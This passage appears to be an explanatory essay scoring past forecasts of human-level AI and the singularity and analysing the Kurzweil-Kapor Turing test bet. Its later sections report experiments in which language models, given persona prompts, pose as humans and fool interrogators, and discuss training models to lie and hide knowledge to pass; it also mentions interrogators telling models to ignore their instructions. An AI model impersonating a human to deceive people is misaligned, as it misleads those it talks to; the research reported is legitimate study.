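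How much it matters that a prediction came true by a different mechanism depends on what its late success is meant to prove. Translation and transcription run on large neural networks, and Kurzweil expected such networks to do most of the world's computing by 2019, but he was wrong about how engineers would build them. He expected a process modelled on the brain's development, in which connections form and compete to survive, whereas engineers mostly fix the layout in advance and adjust the strength of the connections to reduce errors. This is still a fair success for his general idea that cheap computing and neural networks would solve such problems. Driverless cars give him less support, because his 1999 forecast for 2009 relied on sensors in the road. Installing them would have cost about $10,000 a mile, and today's driverless cars don't use them.

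## What dates did Vinge, Moravec, Yudkowsky, de Garis and Goertzel give?

Kurzweil made so many dated forecasts that people can argue about what percentage came true. Other well-known singularitarians gave only a few dates each, mostly for when machines would match or exceed human intelligence. Those are too few for a meaningful percentage, but these writers explained how they arrived at most of their dates, so we can ask which kinds of argument held up.

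### Vinge: 2005 to 2030

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast the creation of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the "singularity" and expected progress to escape human control after it. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been saying the same for thirty years, so Vinge added calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

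Vinge based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level software before computers matched the brain's power, and he expected false starts to delay the software further. At a 1992 workshop, most participants had accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range is almost the same, though he doesn't say he derived it from Moravec's.

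He also described what would happen if his prediction failed. If single neurons do far more computing than most people thought, the machines of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the design of such complex chips. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly around 2005, but this wasn't really the failure he described, because the main cause was heat and chips kept gaining transistors.

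The forecast is hard to score because Vinge allowed four routes to the singularity. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might "wake up", people might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. He remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test, so on a loose reading of the third route, the singularity had happened before his range of dates began.

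In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) used a much stricter definition, which requires creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". He kept his original dates but now called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, so a global disaster would excuse a failed forecast. As of December 2026, the singularity hasn't happened by the stricter definition, and the forecast has four years left. In the less cautious 1993 abstract, Vinge wrote that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a deadline that passed in March 2023.

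### Moravec: a date that moved and then stopped

Hans Moravec revised his date several times and described the changes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). As a student working on computer vision in the early 1970s, he found his laboratory's computer hopelessly slow. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec estimated that the brain performed about a trillion operations per second, a million times as many as the computers he and his colleagues were using.

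In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec derived a similar gap from human vision. He estimated that the visual system applies 10,000 simple operations per second to a whole image of a million points. His computer, a PDP-10, took 160 seconds to apply one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced this figure roughly tenfold, because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of the image. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years, with human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

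That didn't happen in the 1980s, but he had assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the 1970s he had given up on such a project and expected a suitable supercomputer in about twenty years, if AI received as much effort as nuclear weapons research. By the mid-1980s that much effort seemed unlikely too, so he asked instead when ordinary progress would make the hardware cheap.

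In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec put the brain at 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The first date was about hardware, but people sometimes quote it as a forecast of human-level AI, which seems to be a misreading. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), for example, includes an imagined dialogue in which Moravec projects "strong AI" for about 2010. *Mind Children* also contains the phrase "human equivalence in 40 years", which gives 2028, but there too he seems to mean the power of a personal computer. He expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about fifty years, or by about 2038.

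Both hardware forecasts came true early. In 2004, as Moravec reported, Virginia Tech got more than 10 trillion operations per second from 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million. Yudkowsky gives the year as 2008, which is too late. A $700 graphics card reached the same speed in 2017.

Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain by then. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked it out from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

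1. The retina detects edges or motion at a million points, about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion.

He checked this against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He estimated that Deep Blue had a thirtieth of the brain's power, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his own brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because there was no independent evidence for the estimate about Kasparov.

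Moravec expected $1,000 to buy the necessary computing power in the 2020s, and by one measure it does. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card can do at most about 105 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, and its launch price was roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, not including the rest of the computer. Ordinary processors are still about twenty times too slow.

Kurzweil extended much the same curve as Moravec, but his prediction for 2019 was wrong, partly because his estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times higher. Moravec's figure assumed very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one. If price-performance doubles every 21 months, as Epoch AI found for recent AI chips, a 200-fold improvement takes about thirteen years.

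Moravec was less successful at predicting how people would use the hardware. He argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. AI companies have since spent far more than that on training a single model, because millions of people can use the result. Moravec had described this reason himself in the same paper, where he expected large computers to train programs on huge amounts of data and developers to copy the results into many cheaper robots.

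Moravec's forecasts for robots were later than those for computers. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for Scientific American, he expected that by 2010 there would be human-sized robots with minds like a lizard's that could dust and take out the rubbish. In 2010 the closest product most households could buy was a small disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner. His forecast of a freely moving robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040 remains open.

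### Yudkowsky: 2021 or sooner

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, a later version, opened with a question: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens when AIs do the research? The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had made a similar argument in 1985. Suppose that each doubling takes two years of work by researchers with human-level minds. Once AIs are doing the work, the first doubling takes two years, but the AIs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total time is

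2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, the speed becomes infinite after four years. This assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of work. If each one requires r times as much work as the last, the total is 4/(2 − r) years when r is less than 2. That gives eight years if r is 1.5. If r is 2, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years, as before. The argument also omits everything that faster thinking can't speed up. For example, if building a new chip factory always takes a year, any doubling that needs one takes at least a year.

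Papworth's (2005) blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* quotes Yudkowsky's date of 2021, which he reached by combining then-current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. It isn't clear from the passage whether this is the year of human-level AI or of the singularity four years later. The forecast failed on either reading, since the singularity would have come by 2025 at the latest.

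The next line of the essay was "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." Yudkowsky wanted to hurry because he feared that people would use nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, to destroy the world. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes his guess from about 1999 that such technology would arrive "no later than 2010". He had seen a graph projecting that engineers would be able to manipulate things as small as atoms around 2035, but he thought recent laboratory results had put progress ahead of that trend. The technology did not arrive by 2010, so the graph would have given him a better estimate.

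In 1999, Yudkowsky wrote: "The most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020; nanowar, before 2015." (A seed AI is one that improves its own design.) *The Plan to Singularity*, from around the same time, described how a deliberate project might build such an AI before a nanowar. By 2001 he had a small institute, which expected its own AI to surpass people "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". All these dates have passed without the predicted events.

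Yudkowsky has disowned this work, telling readers of his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. People still disagree about whether the early forecasts should count against him. Garfinkel acknowledges that his examples are cherry-picked and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty, but thinks they show a habit of dramatic and overconfident prediction. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the 2001 estimate was followed by a caveat that it was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding. The caveat makes the estimate less overconfident, but it still failed. Yudkowsky's disowning of the early forecasts may be a good reason to expect better ones from him in future, but they remain part of his record.

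He also abandoned the reasoning behind 2021. On his website, Yudkowsky writes that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he explains that the date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much researchers know about intelligence
- how much computing power an AGI needs, given that knowledge

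Only hardware progress can be read off a graph, so even a perfect hardware forecast doesn't give a date for AI. This is a strong objection to Yudkowsky's own early essay and to any attempt to turn Moravec's hardware dates into dates for AI. Hardware still matters, though. Moravec correctly argued, against McCarthy, that the computers of the 1970s were too slow for the methods that eventually worked. Yudkowsky now calls the habit of naming years "cognitively harmful" and avoids it.

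### De Garis: a billion neurons by 2001

In 1993, the Australian researcher Hugo de Garis started the CAM-Brain project at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto. He aimed to build an artificial brain by 2001 with a billion neurons, about 1 per cent of the number in a human brain. Neural circuits would grow inside a specialized computer, and a program modelled on natural selection would keep the ones that worked best.

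He later cut the target to about 75 million neurons, which he hoped would control a robot kitten. His collaborators built the special computer, but Starlab, the Belgian laboratory he had moved to, went bankrupt in 2001, and he never finished the kitten's brain. In 2009 IBM researchers simulated 1.6 billion neurons, reaching his original target eight years late. But their simulation ran much more slowly than a real brain and wasn't intelligent, which shows that a neuron count, though easy to check, is a poor measure of what a machine can do.

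In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis predicted a war late in the 21st century that would kill billions. One side would want to build "artilects", machines trillions of times more intelligent than people, and the other would oppose building them. Nobody can check this forecast for decades. He based it partly on extending Moore's law, which led him to expect that engineers would store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. IBM researchers did this in a laboratory in 2017, but commercial memory chips still need far more atoms for each bit.

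### Goertzel: ten years, if we try

In 2006 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularize the term AGI, gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", which would have meant 2016. He expected the Singularity at Kurzweil's date of 2045 if progress simply continued, but thought a serious effort to build AGI could bring it much closer. He planned to teach his own AGI design, Novamente, in a simulated world, somewhat as parents teach a child.

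The singularity didn't arrive in 2016, but that doesn't refute Goertzel's forecast, which was conditional on people really trying. His projects never had much money, so he can say that nobody did. A critic could point to DeepMind, an AI company that got plenty of money after Google bought it in 2014, but it wasn't building his design. He could have made the forecast checkable by stating a budget and a number of programmers, though someone would still have had to fund the test.

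At a conference in Panama in 2024, Goertzel said human-level AGI could plausibly arrive in three to eight years, between 2027 and 2032. Unlike his earlier prediction, this one didn't depend on an exceptional effort, but the word "plausibly" makes it nearly as hard to score.

### Which forecasts held up?

| Author and date | Forecast | Due | Basis | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | Human equivalence | 1980s | Hardware, with a huge effort | Failed, but the effort never came |
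| Moravec, 1988 | Brain's power for $10 million | Before 2010 | Hardware | Met in 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | Machines surpass people | About 2038 | Hardware | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Hardware | Open |
| De Garis, 1990s | Brain of a billion neurons | 2001 | Project plan | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, by 2001 | Human-level AI or singularity | 2021 | Hardware | Failed |
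| Moravec, 1998 | Brain's power for $1,000 | 2020s | Hardware | Met on graphics cards |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology | 2010 | Laboratory results | Failed |
| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized household robots | 2010 | Hardware | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His institute's AI surpasses people | 2005–2020 | Project plan | Failed |
| De Garis, 2005 | War over artilects | Late 21st century | Hardware and politics | Open |
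| Goertzel, 2006 | Positive singularity | 2016 | Project plan, with a big effort | Can't be scored |
| Goertzel, 2024 | Human-level AGI | 2027–2032 | Recent progress in AI | Open |

The only clear successes are forecasts of what computing power would cost. None of the project plans produced what its author hoped for. One reason may be that de Garis, Yudkowsky and Goertzel were all estimating their own projects. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, mention research suggesting that managers are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take, provided they aren't directly involved in it.

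Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between insight and "grind", meaning a lot of work of a known kind. Grind is fairly predictable, and they think Moore's law may be the ultimate example. Anyone who forecasts that AI will arrive once computers are fast enough is also treating AI as grind, and so has to show that no new insights are needed, but few do. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when such things will be proved. It is a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that nobody had proved by 2012.

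Vinge's range has done better than most of the single dates, mainly because it is 25 years wide and hasn't ended. The range Yudkowsky gave in 2001 was 15 years wide and still failed. A wide range expresses uncertainty more honestly but is less useful for planning.

### Do forecasters pick dates within their own lifetimes?

People have long suspected that those who predict such things are really hoping to be rescued from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She found that each predicted date matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In his version, most favourable predictions of a future technology fall at the latest date the forecaster could still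 live to see.

The five authors don't fit it very well. Vinge, who died in 2024, would have been 85 or 86 in 2030, and Moravec will turn 90 in 2038. But Yudkowsky was 41 or 42 in 2021, Goertzel turned 50 in 2016, and de Garis, born in 1947, is unlikely to live to see a war late in this century.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a much larger collection. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down, and if the forecast was for superhuman AI he used its date unchanged. (By these rules Vinge's forecast becomes 2017, a year he never named.)

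They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the Maes-Garreau law. If the gaps had been spread evenly over thirty years on either side of the expected death, about 18 per cent would have fallen that close by chance. But this tests only whether predicted dates cluster near the end of the forecaster's life. A forecaster who expects AI to arrive when they are 45 doesn't fit the law, but may still be hoping that AI will rescue them.

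They found more support for another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put it 16 to 25 years in the future. Such a date is close enough to make the work seem important, but too distant to embarrass the forecaster soon. Vinge and the later Moravec don't fit the joke, because they kept their dates as the years passed. Vinge's upper limit was 37 years away when he wrote it and is now four years away.

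### The error in the expert comparison

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts. They compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts and found that 34 per cent of the experts' predictions and 39 per cent of the non-experts' were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in their 2014 article.

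It was based on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't classify anyone as an expert or a non-expert. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or an argument, and exactly 62 predictions had that label. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who quoted experts could count as an expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. Sotala agreed that this was probably the mistake.

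Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AGI researchers were the most optimistic and fairly similar to futurists. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so their optimism doesn't necessarily mean that they knew something other AI researchers didn't.

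The error affects neither the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which didn't use the misread column, nor the count of 34 predictions out of 95. But Grace also found that the collection included several predictions from some people, so both results rest on fewer independent opinions than there are predictions.

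## Will a computer pass the Kurzweil-Kapor Turing test by 2029?

Unlike most of these forecasters, Kurzweil agreed with someone else on how to judge one of his dates. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation, a charity that encourages long-term thinking, made it the first wager on its Long Bets site. The $20,000 at stake goes to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins, and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Kapor co-founded, if Kapor wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *By 2029 no computer will have passed the Turing Test*).

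### The rules

Kurzweil drew up the rules in consultation with Kapor and published them on his website as KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). A committee of three people runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or appoint someone, and the two of them choose a third member with views somewhere in between. The committee then picks three judges and three human "foils", people the judges don't know, who compete against the computer. One round of the test, called a trial, has three steps:

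1. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message, for two hours each. This takes eight hours per judge, or 24 hours in total.
2. During the interviews, the computer and the foils all try to seem as human as possible. They may invent their life stories.
3. Each judge decides whether each of the four is a human or a machine, and ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

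The computer passes if at least two of the three judges call it human and its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils. For example, if the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 4, its median rank is 3. If the foils' medians are 4, 3 and 2, the computer ties with one foil and beats another, which satisfies the ranking condition.

The rules bar judges and foils from using machine intelligence, whether in an implant or an ordinary computer. Today this would stop a judge from pasting the transcripts into a chatbot and asking which candidate was the machine.

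The rules require the committee to hold at least three trials in each session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. Suppose a machine is so convincing that each judge ranks the four candidates at random and calls only the lowest one a machine. It would pass a single trial about 56 per cent of the time. If the trials are independent, its chance of passing at least one of three is 92 per cent, at least two 59 per cent, and all three 18 per cent. The committee's reading of the rules could therefore matter as much as the quality of the machine.

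The timing also favors Kurzweil. Either he or a committee member can call a session before 2029 if they raise the money, though the foundation needn't hold more than two of these early sessions. Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer passes at any session, but a failure before the final session doesn't settle it.

### Kapor's argument and Kurzweil's reply

Kapor thought a computer might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win the quiz show Jeopardy, since both depend on recalling facts. He thought impersonating a person was much harder because people have bodies, live in a physical environment, have emotions that shape what they can think, and can reflect on themselves. A computer has no such experiences, so Kapor expected a smart judge to expose it by asking about them.

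Kapor also thought Kurzweil was wrong about how a machine would learn. Kurzweil expected it to read scanned books and millions of websites. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about perception and feeling is tacit, meaning they have never written it down and couldn't fully put it into words. A machine that had read a whole library would still lack this knowledge, and he thought a judge would notice the gaps.

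Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, agreed that responding to emotion is the most complex thing people do, and called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling argument. But he replied that the test measures performance, so the machine has to talk convincingly about feelings, whether or not it has any. He added that it could have a real or virtual body, and could learn by dealing with people directly and by watching them interact online.

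Neither Kurzweil nor Kapor anticipated today's chatbots very well. Language models learned mostly from text, which Kapor thought couldn't be enough, and their developers built them without reverse-engineering the brain, which Kurzweil had counted on.

### Why Kurzweil didn't claim victory in 2014

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy whose first language wasn't English, and it fooled 33 per cent of the judges. The organizers relied on Turing's prediction that, by about the year 2000, machines would fool people 30 per cent of the time after five minutes. But Turing never made that figure the pass mark, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*.

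People around the world congratulated Kurzweil on winning his bet, but in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) said this was premature. He argued that five minutes was too short, and that pretending to be a foreign child in effect restricted the conversation, because judges would excuse odd answers. When he tried the chatbot himself, he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there. It answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number. It also kept complaining that he hadn't told it where he lived, after he had.

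The Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet. Kapor replied "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

Kurzweil was much stricter here than when he graded his own 2009 predictions. One likely reason is that he and Kapor had already written down what would count as passing. He had also warned in *The Singularity Is Near* that people would claim too early that a computer had passed, and that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk those claims.

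### Five minutes, and then fifteen

Language models are far better than Goostman at passing as human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator message a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then choose the human. The interrogators were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and a typical conversation contained only eight messages.

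Jones and Bergen gave some of the models a "persona" prompt instructing them to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew about internet culture. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran a 15-minute version of the test with 205 new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

| Machine | Time limit | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
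|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

The prompt made a large difference. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but are less good at working out how. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4o no persona in these games, so its low score is not a fair measure of what it could do.

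The results also weaken Kapor's argument, at least for short conversations. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to spot the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because people have written so much about experiences like falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried standard tricks such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, but few did either.

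It's odd that interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over real people 73 per cent of the time. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they should have chosen it about half the time, so they were picking up a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. With practice and feedback, they might learn that the slangy introvert was usually the machine. They got no feedback between games, but the judges in the bet could study published experiments beforehand.

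### A test that the model failed

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) got almost the opposite result. They brought people into a laboratory at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and let them talk to a person and to GPT-4-Turbo for as long as they liked. The interrogators identified the model in 36 of 37 games.

They also ran Turing's original parlour game, in which a man pretends to be a woman and competes against a real one. On their reading of Turing, a computer passes if interrogators do no better against it than against the man. Interrogators were right in only 16 of the 37 games with the man, so the model failed by a wide margin.

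Short time limits probably aren't the main reason other researchers' models passed, though Temtsin and colleagues suggest they may explain it. Half of that team's own games against the model lasted less than about 12 minutes. Every game in Jones and Bergen's longer experiment lasted 15 minutes, and the models still passed. Duration also had no significant effect on accuracy within the laboratory games.

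The choice of model and prompt seems more important. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and Temtsin and colleagues told it to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes, which might well seem suspicious coming from a student. Jones and Bergen chose their persona after trying five prompts and seven models, and without it even GPT-4.5 usually lost.

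The interrogators' motivation may matter too. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) found that the same model passed when people talked to it alone for two minutes but failed when they talked to it and a person side by side for five minutes, with a bonus for both humans if the interrogator chose correctly. About a quarter of Jones and Bergen's participants took ELIZA for the human, and Rahimov and his colleagues think this is because some weren't paying attention. But Jones and Bergen found that some people chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic and they didn't expect that from an AI.

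Time could still matter in the bet's longer interviews. In a 15-minute game, the interrogator splits their attention between two conversations, so each gets about seven and a half minutes. The bet gives each candidate 120 minutes, about sixteen times as long. Among people recruited online, LLaMa's score fell from 65 per cent in the five-minute games to 56 per cent in the 15-minute ones. That drop is small enough to be chance, but a drop is what one would expect if extra time helps the interrogator.

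A two-hour interview also lets a judge ask about a childhood friend at the start and return to the subject ninety minutes later, or teach the candidate a new game and see how it learns. Jones and Bergen agree that tests of an hour or more might be harder, and suggest using experts in AI or psychology as interrogators and offering prizes.

However, all the models in these experiments were more than a year old by December 2026. Newer models are better at keeping track of a long conversation, so GPT-4-Turbo's failure does not show that a computer will fail in 2029. The experiments show that a machine can pass a short test against ordinary people, but not whether one could pass a two-hour test against well-prepared judges.

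The argument over these experiments looks a lot like the disputes over Turing test passes that Kurzweil predicted for 2019. His Turing test prediction for 2029 could come true even if he loses the bet, because only the bet requires a pass under a particular set of rules.

### Other ways to win or lose

A machine capable enough to pass the test might still fail it because of how its developers trained it. One trader commenting on *AGI When?*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, argues that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules.

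Kurzweil could probably find a computer that will pose as a person. Whoever calls a session chooses or supplies the computer, so he needs only one willing team. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both posed as people after just a written instruction, although keeping up the lie for 24 hours of interviews would be harder. Developers can also retrain a model whose weights are public, such as LLaMA, to play a human. But the owner of the best available model may not want it to impersonate people, in which case Kurzweil might have to use a weaker one.

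The machine could also give itself away by knowing too much or answering too quickly. A witness who can discuss tax law, Finnish poetry and organic chemistry equally well, and answers within seconds, doesn't seem human. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something tended to be right. The machine therefore has to hide much of its knowledge and type at a human speed.

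The same Manifold trader thinks it would be fair for Kapor to win because the machine was too clever, since Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a person exactly. The trader seems right, and Kurzweil accepted the point in 2002. He wrote that a convincing invented life is harder to defend than a real one, so a machine would "need to surpass native human intelligence" to pass. The rules can change if they prove unfair or conflict with Turing's purpose of identifying human-level intelligence, but both men must agree to any change while they are available.

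Finally, one of them could concede. Kapor might decide that machines have plainly reached the level he doubted and that a formal test would waste effort. Kurzweil has less reason to concede before the deadline. On 24 September 2026, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, on the Hungarian site itmania.hu, reported that he was standing by his decades-old forecast for around 2029.

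### Why the odds differ

Barnett (2020) posted a question on the forecasting site Metaculus asking whether an AI would pass the bet's version of the test before 2030. In October 2025 the site put the chance at 85 per cent, based on 525 forecasters. Traders on Manifold have been much less confident:

| Manifold market | Date | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* | July 2025 | 60% |
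| Two markets on the bet's version of the test | November 2025 | 52% and 55% |
| The main market, with 985 traders | June 2026 | 54% |

The November prices come from Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, and the June price comes from a list of markets by Manifold user Daniel Reeves. Long Bets requires both sides to stake the same amount, as the essayist Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. The bet is therefore close to fair at Manifold's prices.

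Part of the gap could come from what traders think they are betting on. The July market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so traders must consider disputes, delays and awkward rules as well as the machine's ability. But one of the November markets had the same title as Barnett's question and stood at 55 per cent, so the wording can't explain the whole gap.

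The two sites also combine opinions differently. Metaculus shows a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, while Manifold's market price is closer to an average weighted by how much people stake. Suppose two-thirds of a crowd say 85 per cent, and the rest say 5 per cent because they doubt that any machine will pass under these rules. The median is 85 per cent, but the average is 58 per cent. Because Manifold uses play money, a trader who thinks the chance is 85 per cent has little reason to tie up that money until 2030 to correct the price.

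Forecasters on Metaculus don't seem entirely consistent either. On the similar question of when an AI will first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test, the median date from 175 forecasters is 10 May 2029 (Metaculus, 2022). That implies a chance of only a little over 50 per cent by the end of 2029, close to Manifold's price.

The lower odds look more reasonable. Even a machine that judges couldn't distinguish from a person would have only a 59 per cent chance in one session if it had to pass two trials out of three. To justify 85 per cent, one has to expect a lenient committee, several sessions, or a machine that seems more human than the foils. GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the foils for five minutes, so this is possible, but the bet's judges will have much more time and will probably be harder to fool.

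## How does the forecast of human-level AI by 2029 look after large language models?

Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that machines will reach the human level by 2029, seemed extreme in 1999 but seems fairly ordinary in December 2026, when some founders of leading AI laboratories give dates close to 2029 or earlier. The forecast could still prove wrong, and it is hard to judge because Kurzweil has described the human level in several ways.

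### What Kurzweil forecast

In the 2029 chapter of his 1999 book, Kurzweil writes that it is "difficult to cite human capabilities of which machines are incapable", which is the closest he comes to saying outright that machines match people. He adds that computers consistently perform at their best, while human competence varies a lot from person to person. In the prologue, he expects the line between human and machine capabilities to become hard to draw as early as the 2010s, which was too soon.

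By 2005 Kurzweil was using the Turing test as his measure. He expected computers to pass it by the end of the 2020s, and took a pass to show intelligence indistinguishable from a person's. But the front flap of his book that year describes his earlier forecast as computers rivalling "the full range of human intelligence at its best". That is a much harder standard to meet, because most people could pass a Turing test but nobody is the best at everything.

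In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, a Fortune interview, O'Keefe (2013) asked Kurzweil how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain. Kurzweil answered that he had consistently said 2029. He thought computers were already better at logic, while people were still better at emotional intelligence, such as being funny. According to the jacket of his 2024 book, AI will exceed human levels by the end of the decade and become "superintelligent" during the 2030s. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine.

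The predicted date has stayed at 2029 for 27 years, but the description of human-level AI has varied. The easiest version to meet requires a computer to pass a respectable Turing test. The hardest requires that nobody can name anything people can do that machines can't, including physical skills. AGI, as most people use the term, falls between the two.

The forecast of a singularity in 2045 is separate from the 2029 forecast because it compares a year's output of machines with all of humanity, rather than one machine with one person. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would buy 10^35 calculations per second each year. He put the combined capacity of all human brains at 10^26, so the machines bought in a single year would have a billion times that capacity.

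The sixteen years between the two dates are a little odd, because Kurzweil also wrote in 1999 that a computer that reached the human level would "necessarily roar past it", since it would remember more, work faster and copy its knowledge to other machines. Many forecasters now expect the step from human-level to vastly superhuman AI to take a year or two, because AI would do the research.

### What AI researchers expected

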